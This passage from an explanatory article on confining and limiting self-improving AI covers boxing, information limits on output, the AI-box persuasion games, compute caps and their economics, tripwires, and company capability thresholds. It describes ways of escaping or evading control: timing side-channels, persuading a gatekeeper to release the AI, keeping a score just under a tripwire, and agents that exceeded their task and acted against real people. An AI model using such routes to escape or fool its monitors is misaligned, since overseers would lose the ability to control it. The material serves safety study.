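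The proposal could make it hard for the systems to improve themselves. Simulating a whole physical world, including the systems' own hardware, would take an enormous amount of computation. Developers would need less if they simulated a simple world and ran the minds as separate programs, as many video games do with their characters. But the systems would then find no trace of their own workings in the world around them, and could not improve themselves unless the developers gave them special access. Chalmers did not see this as entirely a drawback, since people could study the early systems without worrying about an intelligence explosion. If all went well, they could first allow limited communication, and later give the systems access to the real world and their own code.

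### Yampolskiy's confinement problem and graded communication

Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the singularity* (2012) turned Chalmers's idea into a computer-security problem. The task is to keep an AI in an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, over legitimate or covert channels, unless whoever is in charge of the confinement has authorised the exchange. The AI may still communicate under this definition, but any unauthorised exchange counts as an escape.

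The definition builds on four rules that Lampson wrote for ordinary programs, which Yampolskiy restates:

- **Total isolation:** a confined program calls no other program.
- **Transitivity:** if it does call a program that nobody has reason to trust, that program must be confined as well.
- **Masking:** the person who runs the program must be able to determine everything it puts into its legitimate and covert channels.
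- **Enforcement:** the supervising software makes sure that what goes into the covert channels conforms to that person's specifications.

The transitivity rule has the clearest consequence for self-improvement. Any module the system writes or successor it trains is another untrusted program and needs the same confinement. Boxing the first version but running the second on an ordinary server breaks the rule.

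Yampolskiy also proposed graded levels of communication. According to *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), the higher levels restrict input and output more tightly. Operators start at a high level and move down step by step until they reach the amount of communication they need. This is sensible when the risk comes from bugs that show up early, but less reassuring when a system has a reason to behave well until the restrictions loosen. If the system improves itself, operators must also decide whether to return to the strictest level after every change.

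Yampolskiy did not expect the protocol to hold indefinitely. In the paper's abstract, he claimed only that it "might delay" harm while people benefit from the system. He hoped the delay would give researchers time to find a permanent solution. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he concluded that boxing was unlikely to succeed with powerful systems.

### Counting the bits

Restricting the answers makes it possible to calculate how much information leaves through the legitimate channel. Suppose an AI must reply to each question by choosing one of eight options. Three yes-or-no choices are enough to pick out one option from eight, so a reply carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. In general, *n* answers with *k* options each carry at most

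*n* × log₂ *k* bits

A thousand answers therefore carry at most 3,000 bits, or 375 bytes, which is about 60 words of plain English text.

The channel's limit depends only on how many different outputs the readers could receive, so the system cannot exceed it, however clever it is. It could not, for example, send out a copy of a large model. A model with a billion weights, stored at two bytes each, is 2 billion bytes, and sending it at three bits per answer would take more than 5 billion answers.

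The limit holds only if the choice of option is all that anyone outside can observe. If the AI can refuse to answer, refusal is a ninth option. If the AI controls when its answer arrives, and readers can distinguish 1,024 arrival times, each answer can carry another 10 bits, over three times as much as the choice itself. To prevent this, operators would have to release every answer on a fixed schedule. The limit also doesn't count covert channels through the hardware, although *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) describes a physical box meant to cap the total information that can leave during an episode.

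Limiting the number of bits an AI can output restricts how many different messages it can send, but not how much harm they can do, which depends on what people have decided to do in response to each message. One bit is enough to cause a disaster if the question is whether to release the AI. A thousand answers about which experiment to run next could shape a whole research programme, even though they would fit into a short paragraph.

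Restricting each answer to fewer options is not always safer. An answer of "yes", "no" or "undetermined" carries at most about 1.6 bits, while a probability given to three figures carries roughly 10. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* notes that the richer answer increases the risk but may also reduce the need for follow-up questions. The total information released over the whole experiment is therefore a better guide than the size of one reply. Nobody has established what total would be safe, and Babcock and colleagues listed the information-theoretic limits of safe communication as an open problem in 2017.

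Any such limit on output is hard to keep in self-improvement research, because the most valuable product is usually new code or a new set of weights. Researchers can learn how well a successor scored through a 3-bit channel, but if they take the successor itself out of the container to use it, they let out billions of bytes that the system helped to choose.

### Vinge's argument from speed

A cap on the number of answers does not limit how long the system can think about each one. Vinge's objection to confinement rests on this point. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. In reply, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) asks readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. Vinge had little doubt that, over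 several years of their own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

At that ratio, the prisoner has almost two years to prepare its next answer while the masters spend a minute reading the last one. If they go home for eight hours, it has more than 900 years. For the argument to hold, the prisoner needs to surpass humans only in speed. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and expected "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind, to be profoundly different.

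The argument assumes that the system keeps thinking between exchanges. Operators can pause a program while they read, and many AI models compute only while they are producing an answer, so they gain nothing from a slow reader. Extra thinking time also brings no new evidence. A prisoner who thinks for 900 years about one short message still has only that message to go on, and learns more about the masters only at the masters' pace. Vinge doubted that speed could make up for every limitation, and asked whether a thousand years of thinking would give a dog any human insight. His argument applies most strongly to a system that runs continuously, already knows a great deal about people and can test its ideas in many exchanges. An autonomous research agent could meet all three conditions.

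### The AI-box role-plays

In 2002 Yudkowsky began playing the part of a confined AI in what he called the AI-box game, to answer people who said that no AI could persuade them to release it. The other player is a gatekeeper with sole authority to let the AI out. The two type to each other in private for at least two hours. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily agrees to the release, so tricking the gatekeeper does not count. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper may resist in any way, including dropping out of character, but must keep talking.

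Yudkowsky won the first two games, staking $10 against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and $20 against David McFadzean in July. He wrote out the full rules only afterwards, but says he followed the AI player's rules in both games. According to his essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, people then began offering to stake thousands of dollars. He played three more games, won one, lost two and stopped. These later opponents seemed to him more curious than convinced that no AI could persuade them.

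Other people have repeated the game. Justin Corwin played 26 times, with no time limit and against opponents he approached himself, and won many but not all of the games. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* reports a later defeat under the two-hour rule. Nobody registered these games in advance as a series, so there is no way to tell how many failed attempts went unreported.

Under the rules, neither player may reveal anything but the outcome unless both consent. Yudkowsky has not released transcripts of his games because he thinks readers would say they would have acted differently. Without transcripts, nobody else can examine what happened or judge whether a trained gatekeeper or a simple office rule would have prevented it. A laboratory preparing its staff to guard a real AI would want those records.

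Three wins in five games is too few to estimate a success rate. Even if the games were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95%, and the players chose one another. The higher stakes may have made gatekeepers more stubborn, or the later opponents may have been different sorts of people, but three high-stakes games are too few to tell. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

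If the reported outcomes are honest, they do count against the claim that a text conversation cannot change the mind of someone who has firmly decided to refuse. Some people changed their minds within hours, while talking to another human. The games don't show how well a real AI would do. It could be much more capable than Yudkowsky and have months instead of hours. But a real gatekeeper would have more to lose than $10, and could consult colleagues or test what the AI said. In the game, the AI player decides how any such test turns out. Yudkowsky suggested further trials with a committee of gatekeepers, which would be closer to how a careful laboratory might work.

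Drawing on the game, Babcock and colleagues advised in 2016 against any two-way conversation with a system past some level of ability. They recommended care even with logs and performance figures. Researchers tend to treat these as measurements, but they are also output if the system can influence what they contain. A log file of one million bytes holds over 2,600 times as much information as a thousand eight-option answers.

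### Withholding information from the system

Operators can also limit what the system learns. An AI that knows nothing about its operators has little it can use to influence them, which is why Chalmers wanted to stop information from leaking into his simulated world. But it is hard to know how much a given piece of information reveals.

Bostrom worried that a superintelligence could infer a surprising amount from very little. It might learn about its makers from design choices in its source code, or about physics from the behaviour of its circuits. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* makes the same point about questions. An AI asked how much weight a steel bridge can carry, for example, could infer that the people asking live under gravity, work metal and need to cross gaps. The paper ranks limits on input below limits on output.

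The paper supports this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. An ideal reasoner could use this measure to weigh every explanation of what it had seen, favoring simpler ones. No algorithm can calculate it for all data, but a superintelligence would approximate it better than people can. The operators would therefore have no reliable way of knowing how much they had revealed.

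Inference has limits because many different worlds are compatible with the same short message. No amount of reasoning about steel bridges will reveal a particular employee's name. An AI's surroundings can reveal that sort of detail, however, as they did for the agent that worked out its operator's name in AISI's sandbox. Withholding information can still work for specific facts, such as the questions in an upcoming test or, when several oracles check one another, the other oracles' goals.

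A program that rewrites itself has to read its own code, which is one of the sources of information Bostrom worried about. Developers can remove names, comments and unrelated files, but they cannot hide the code they want the system to improve.

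## Limits on compute, memory, time and knowledge

Developers who want a program to improve its own code have to show it the code, but they can still limit its other resources. Bostrom calls this stunting, and it relies on capability depending on resources. AI companies have made their models more capable by training them with more computation and data, but they also keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation, so limiting computation only loosely limits capability.

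### What each limit restricts

| Resource | How a cap should hold capability down | What can weaken the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Smaller models, fewer experiments, fewer copies of the AI at work | Better algorithms |
| Memory and storage | A ceiling on the size of the model and on what it can keep | Compression, and small models that match older large ones |
| Running time | Fewer steps in which to search, plan or improve | Faster code, or more machines working at once |
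| Data | Gaps in what the system knows | Training data that the system writes itself |
| Power | A ceiling on all the computation at one site | More efficient chips and algorithms |
| Spending | No purchases of extra compute, data or labor | Free services, or money that the system earns |

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three uses of compute. Training compute produces a model, experimental compute tests research ideas, and inference compute runs finished models, including any that do research. A cap on one use does not stop the others from growing. The paper cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments took the rest. A cap on the size of the final run would therefore have left most of that research unrestricted. Inference can also expand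 quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

Time limits are also of little use without limits on hardware, because an hour on a thousand computers is a thousand computer-hours.

A limit on data has to allow for data that the system produces. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, count the effective amount as

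*D*ₑ = *D*ᵣ + *ρD*ₛ

where *D*ᵣ is real data, *D*ₛ is synthetic data and *ρ* is the usefulness of a synthetic item compared with a real one. If developers supply a million documents and the system writes four million more, each a quarter as useful, it has the equivalent of two million. Control over data may still be worth more than it seems. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of training text. If Millidge is right, a team that controls the data also controls part of what other people call better algorithms.

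Power caps are attractive because operators can enforce them at the electricity supply without knowing what the software is doing. Physics also limits what a given amount of power can do. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least *k*_B*T* ln 2 of energy, where *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a one-megawatt facility cannot erase more than about 3.5 × 10²⁶ bits a second. Existing chips use far more energy than this minimum, so better hardware could do much more under the same power cap.

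Jafari and colleagues also show why a cap may have no effect. Power, memory bandwidth and data links each limit how fast a system can learn, and only the tightest limit has any effect. If slow memory already keeps half the processors idle, removing a quarter of the processors may not slow the system down.

Spending limits stop a system from renting more computers elsewhere. They can also break an economic loop in which a more capable AI earns more money, the money buys more compute, and the compute is used to build a still more capable AI. Experimenters can break this loop by giving the system no accounts and no customers. A company that pays for its next model with revenue from the last one would have to change its business to break the loop.

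### Bostrom's dilemma

Stunting has to be strong enough to keep a system from improving itself beyond its operators' control, but weak enough to leave it useful. Such a level may exist, but Bostrom saw no reliable way to find it.

Engineers often find a safe limit by raising the load on an expendable component in small steps until it fails. But operators who raise an AI's resources step by step may learn where the limit was only after the system has passed it, and each improvement the system makes to itself moves the limit.

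A system's skills also improve unevenly as compute increases. A single compute cap applies to all of them, so it might leave a system too weak to design a useful medicine but strong enough to find flaws in its container. For many uses, developers could reduce this problem by withholding knowledge of computer security. They cannot separate skills this way in self-improvement research, because the useful skill and the dangerous one are largely the same. As a system gets better at AI research, its operators learn more from it, but it also gets closer to improving itself without them.

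### Holding a system near human level

One response is to limit an AGI to a level of ability that people already live with. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes holding it at or below the level of an average person. Artificial stupidity here means limitations that developers deliberately introduce so that a machine matches human ability at a task. Video-game designers already do this when they make computer-controlled enemies miss their first shot.

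Trazzi and Yampolskiy start from estimates that the brain has about 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses, which suggests at most 10¹⁵ bits of storage, and performs at most about 10¹⁷ operations a second. They consider the storage figure far too high for a cap, because a machine might store knowledge much more compactly. They prefer 10⁷ bits, a little over a megabyte, which Alan Turing mentioned in 1950 as a practicable size for a machine that could hold a conversation. They call anything above about 10 gigabytes unsafe, since the system could then hold roughly the whole text of the English Wikipedia.

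They would also slow the system's thinking. Its short-term memory would hold only two or three pointers to items in long-term memory, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Like people, it would take longer to make more complicated decisions.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy do not think a cap on operations is enough. Evolution shaped the brain for particular tasks, and nothing guarantees that its methods are efficient, so a better-designed machine could outthink a person with fewer operations. They therefore add limits in software. The system would not be allowed to rewrite its own code, which its developers might encrypt, and it would have some human biases. One is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to misjudge how long a plan will take, which is supposed to make the system bad at planning a takeover. Nobody has tested whether such biases would have these effects. They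 also hope confirmation bias would strengthen a belief in helping people, but it could equally strengthen a harmful belief.

The storage figures don't suit today's AI well. Ten million bits hold 625,000 weights of 16 bits each, and a model with a billion weights needs 1,600 times as much storage. The looser limit of 10 gigabytes would allow a model with five billion weights, which might be well above or well below human level, depending on how its developers trained it.

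A human-level ceiling also gives less protection in self-improvement research than elsewhere, because humans built the AI systems that exist now. If each copy of a system is as able as one good engineer, a thousand copies are equivalent to a large laboratory working around the clock. Trazzi and Yampolskiy's ban on self-modification would prevent self-improvement experiments altogether. They argue that a system of at most human intelligence could not persuade people to change its code, but human players in the AI-box role-plays did persuade some gatekeepers to release them.

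The paper acknowledges several limitations. Its proposal assumes that the first AGI will imitate the brain with neural networks. A system under such heavy constraints may not be generally intelligent, and forbidding it to change itself may conflict with keeping it open to correction. The design also provides no way to build a safe superintelligence.

### Whether a cap stops growth or slows it

Suppose a cap does slow a self-improving system. Whether it also prevents runaway growth depends on how strongly capability feeds back into further improvement. Jafari and colleagues study this with the equation

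d*I*/d*t* = *aI*ᵖ

Here *I* is capability, *t* is time, *a* sets the overall speed and *p* is the strength of the feedback. If *p* is 1, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, and growth is exponential. If *p* is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If *p* is above 1, doubling the capability more than doubles the speed, and capability becomes infinite at a definite time

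*T* = *I*₀¹⁻ᵖ / (*a*(*p* − 1))

where *I*₀ is the starting capability. Suppose *I*₀ is 1, *a* is 0.5 a year and *p* is 1.5. Then *T* = 1/(0.5 × 0.5) = 4 years. A cap that halves *a* doubles this to 8 years.

| Years | *p* = 0.5, *a* = 0.5 | *p* = 1, *a* = 0.5 | *p* = 1.5, *a* = 0.5 | *p* = 1.5, *a* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite | 4 |
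| 6 | 6.3 | 20 | – | 16 |
| 8 | 9 | 55 | – | infinite |

No real system can become infinitely capable, so the result means that growth becomes extremely fast before something outside the equation stops it. With *p* at 1 or below, capability never becomes infinite, although it can still become very large. A cap that only lowers *a* delays growth proportionally, so a tenfold delay requires a tenfold reduction in *a*.

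A cap might also lower *p*. Jafari and colleagues divide the feedback into a part from better algorithms and a part from the extra resources a more capable system obtains. If algorithms contribute 0.8 and growing compute contributes 0.5, freezing compute lowers the total from 1.3 to 0.8, and runaway growth becomes impossible. But if algorithms alone contribute 1.2, growth runs away "even with frozen resources", and the cap only postpones it.

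A limit on running time, by contrast, ends the growth whatever the value of *p*, but how much growth it allows depends on when the run takes place. On the four-year path in the table, a two-week experiment would raise capability by about 2% at the start, by 17% after 3.5 years, and by more than 160% after 3.9 years. A time limit therefore becomes less safe as growth speeds up, unless the operators shorten it or halt the run when growth passes a set rate.

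### The assumptions, and the missing unit

The worked numbers assume that *a* and *p* stay constant and that one number can represent a system's capability. Real feedback may come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary steps, where AI can improve only one. If each step takes half the computation, eliminating the first step's computation only doubles the overall efficiency, and further progress depends on improving the second. Some improvements also have a low limit. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best become twice as fast.

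The larger weakness is that there is no agreed unit for *I*. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts benchmark points, which do not always represent the same improvement in ability, with degrees Celsius, which always represent the same amount of extra heat. Without an agreed unit, it is hard to tell how large a step a new model is, or whether progress is exponential.

The choice of scale can hide a runaway. The path that becomes infinite after four years can also be measured with a different score, *J* = 1 − 1/√*I*, which starts at 0, rises by a steady 0.25 a year and reaches its maximum of 1 after four years. Progress on this score would look like models gaining 25 percentage points a year on an ordinary benchmark. Both scores rank every system in the same order, so we cannot tell from the ranking alone which describes capability better.

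Jafari and colleagues try to fix the scale with benchmark losses, which measure how far a model's answers are from correct. They take the logarithm of each loss relative to the lowest possible loss on that task. This makes the unit measurable, but it creates a problem for the theory, because capability cannot become infinite on a scale that stops at the lowest possible loss.

They propose to estimate *p* from an operator's own records by plotting the speed of improvement against capability. Near the threshold, this takes a lot of data. Distinguishing a *p* of 1.05 from 1 requires about four times as many independent measurements as distinguishing 1.1 from 1. Even with enough data, the estimate depends on the capability scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability, including straight lines and hyperbolas, which rise towards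 infinity as the runaway path does. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models. This makes recent acceleration fairly likely but does not determine *p*.

### Can research effort replace compute?

Economists have studied the same question by asking which inputs AI research needs. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, research effort may grow enormously while the number of chips stays the same. A compute cap then holds progress back only if the additional effort cannot make up for the lack of compute.

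In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assumed that AI had fully automated AI research and asked when software progress would then accelerate without more hardware. The answer depends on the returns to research, meaning the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If this number is above 1, each round of progress provides more than enough extra effort for the next, so progress accelerates, but if it is below 1, ideas become harder to find faster than the AI researchers improve, and growth slows.

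Skeptics reply that a laboratory must test its ideas, however many it has, and that tests at the scale of the best models take a great deal of compute. Supporters of the software-only case answer that better researchers can choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this with data. They describe research output *F* as a combination of compute *K* and labor *L*:

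*F* = (*γK*ʳ + (1 − *γ*)*L*ʳ)¹ᐟʳ, where *r* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

The weight *γ* sets the importance of compute, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes when *σ* is above 1 and complements, like ovens and bakers, when it is below 1. A fixed compute cap has very different effects in the two cases. In the table, compute stays at 1, both inputs have equal weight, and only labor increases.

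| Research labor | Output if *σ* = 0.5 | Output if *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 266 |

With complements, output never exceeds 2, however many AI researchers are added, so the cap limits the rate of progress. With substitutes, there is no such limit, and runaway growth is possible, but only if ideas do not become harder to find too quickly. With complements, runaway growth would require each advance to make the next so much easier that human researchers alone could set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

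To estimate *σ*, they collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably substitutes. This method gave *σ* = 2.58, which would mean that a compute cap does little to slow research.

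Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers may need experiments close to the size of the largest current models, and so need more compute as those models grow. When they replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. An elasticity below zero is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments, so a compute cap would greatly slow research.

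The data are not good enough to show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training. That assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, although this number is a central input to the second version. Their headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages are estimates. The first result also depends on how compute prices are calculated. Another method lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings "inconclusive".

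### Two newer estimates

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to models, such as Eth and Davidson's, that measure all research effort with a single number. Such models imply that enough first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research an AI produces per unit of compute.

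Runaway growth needs both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do hold everything up. If only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more and more tasks. The condition is

min(*r*_E, *r*_C) > 1

where *r*_E and *r*_C are the returns to research for efficiency and capability. Tadepalli estimates *r*_C at 3.45 and *r*_E at 1.07, with a 95% interval for efficiency from 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that allow for the uncertainty, runaway growth occurs 49% of the time. Among the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress it never occurs, and among the fastest fifth it occurs in 85%.

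The condition does not depend on the amount of compute, so in this model a smaller fixed supply delays the acceleration but cannot prevent it. However, the model covers only the inference compute that runs AI researchers. It omits the shortages of training and experimental compute that worry Whitfill and Wu's skeptics, so the 49% is not an estimate of the chance that a full compute cap would fail.

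Cunningham and colleagues are more doubtful that the feedback is already strong enough. They multiply three quantities, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds 1:

(return to research) × (gain in research per unit of AI capability) × (gain in capability from better algorithms)

They put the first at 1 and the third at 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. The second must then exceed about 0.15, so each extra index point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speedup from AI after the index had risen 16 points, or about 9% a point. People probably overestimate their own speedup, so the true figure may be lower, although Cunningham and colleagues think it is rising.

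This result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. They also cite an estimate that efficiency across the whole training process grows tenfold a year. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7% a point, so the reported speedup would be enough.

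### How efficiency gains wear away a cap

A cap on compute limits the number of operations, so developers can do more under the same cap as algorithms become more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, after two years they can do what once took nine times as much compute. To keep the same effect, regulators or laboratory managers would have to halve the cap about every seven and a half months, or about every three and a half months if efficiency grew tenfold a year. Estimates in the literature range from 1.5 times a year for small models to tenfold for the full process.

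A compute limit can also become less effective within one experiment. If an agent rewrites its scaffold so that each attempt at a task takes half the computation, it can make twice as many attempts under its original budget. Such savings are one of the most natural goals for a self-improvement experiment, so a successful run makes the limit less restrictive.

Some efficiency gains may need scale, however. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version with the formula

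*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* stays at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, and raising it further has no effect. A compute cap would then be a real ceiling. They cite evidence that past algorithmic progress did help large models more than small ones. But researchers may have found methods for large models because that was what their companies were building. Under a lasting cap, they would have reason to look for methods that work at a small scale.

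Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable of their time. A cap of 10²⁶ operations on each training run would not have prevented Anthropic from training those models. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both claims can be true, because researchers may need a lot of compute for experiments to find methods that reduce the compute needed for the final training run. If so, a cap on all of a company's compute would slow it more than a cap on the size of its largest run.

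OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the results for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast, whereas standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

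The break could have happened without a sudden improvement in algorithms. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum comment, suggests that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and may then have solved the problem, applied two years of human research all at once and used compute that had meanwhile become available. The commenter presents this as the default explanation, not as established fact. If it is right, a compute cap would have prevented part of the drop. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives more weight to compute efficiency, seeing it as a very large component of the acceleration in AI research. The published losses alone are not enough to separate the effects of compute and efficiency, because they do not show how much compute went into each model.

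Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies set common limits on loss, along with other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit would capture efficiency gains that a compute cap misses. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale, largely because of reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also develop better training methods while they waited, and so advance faster once the limit rose.

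## Tripwires, capability thresholds and shutdown

The common limit on loss that Pachocki proposed is a tripwire. Somebody repeatedly measures the system, compares the result with a condition written down in advance, and halts the experiment if the condition holds. They then investigate, and resume only if they find a good reason to.

Restarting after an alarm without investigating the cause can defeat the alarm, because a team that restarts until no alarm goes off is selecting for systems that the alarm cannot detect. Suppose an alarm catches a dangerous design nine times out of ten, and the team responds to each halt with a small change and a restart. If the catches are independent, the design has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% chance of getting past the alarm at least once in ten attempts.

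AISI has published an example of the later steps. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in a test of hacking ability had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and committed to controlling internet access more tightly, monitoring tests as they run, and reviewing how it designs tests and their environments before resuming them. By October 1 it had made these changes and could resume most of its testing. Stating the conditions for a restart in advance made it harder to resume out of impatience. But AISI halted the tests only after the agents had acted, whereas a tripwire is supposed to trigger a halt earlier.

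### What a tripwire can watch

Danaher's commentary for IEET describes Bostrom's three kinds of tripwire. Behavioural tripwires are detectors around a boxed AI that react to any attempt to get out, such as by sending a radio signal. Ability tripwires are regular tests that stop the project if a new skill appears, a skill improves too fast or the system comes close to a threshold. Content tripwires monitor the system's internal processing for suspicious changes, for instance in how it represents its final goals.

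A behavioural tripwire reacts only once the system has tried something, so the container must withstand the attempt. An ability tripwire can react earlier, but self-improvement researchers want abilities to grow, so they must decide beforehand how much growth is too much. A content tripwire could give the earliest warning if people could reliably read a model's internal processing. In practice, many developers have a second AI model review an agent's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracked the properties that make such monitoring possible in AISI's tests of unreleased models. It found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

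Every tripwire must be off limits to the AI, as Babcock and colleagues require. In a self-improvement experiment, the tripwire therefore has to use tamper-proof logs and run outside the code that the system may edit. The AI must also be unable to inspect the tripwire, because a system that knows which score will halt the run can keep its score just below that level.

Bostrom thought tripwires could be useful during development, in combination with other methods. He worried that an advanced AI might subvert them in a way nobody anticipated, and that developers might lose patience with repeated halts. Even a low false-alarm rate can cause repeated halts. A monitor that checks a system once a minute and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks will halt a two-week run about twice on average. Developers can make the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more real problems.

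### Company thresholds as slow tripwires

AI companies apply a similar loop to whole models, over months instead of minutes. They set thresholds in their safety policies and run rounds of evaluations to check whether a model has reached them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI that does AI research.

| Policy | Trigger | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), "High" | A model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls that meet OpenAI's "High" standard |
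| The same framework, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, July 2026) | Models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or a doubled pace of AI progress, plausibly due in large part to automation | Security research, full logging of AI development, alignment assessments, stronger internal attack testing, and published risk reports with outside review |
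| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), acceleration | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress over historical rates | Stronger protection against theft of the weights, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |
| The same framework, automation | AI that can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | The same review, with a higher level of security |

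OpenAI's "Critical" threshold comes closest to a tripwire in Bostrom's sense, because reaching it halts development. The measures in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) are mostly things to build and disclose, and they do not include halting development. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that at its own threshold Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic describes these goals as public targets by which it will grade itself, not hard commitments.

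The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry. A developer past the threshold should be able to make a strong argument that neither a hostile state nor a malicious employee could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. The argument should allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic will not commit to these measures unilaterally. It reasons that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It does commit to following the recommendations if it can be confident that its competitors are following them too.

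Several of the triggers depend on the pace of progress, which takes time to measure. One trigger for OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is a shorter time between model generations, such as four weeks. If that pace has to last several months, at least three generations could appear before the condition is met. A company that waited for this evidence would stop very late, although the other trigger, a superhuman research agent, could be reached sooner.

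Anthropic's wording allows it to act earlier, because the threshold applies if the company observes *or expects* the doubled pace. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic used this provision on November 10, 2026, when it said in a stock-market filing that it had now met the threshold. It based this judgment on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its current models. A day earlier, it had written that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

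A forecast gives earlier warning than a measurement but is harder for outsiders to check. METR writes that much of the unpublished evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it.

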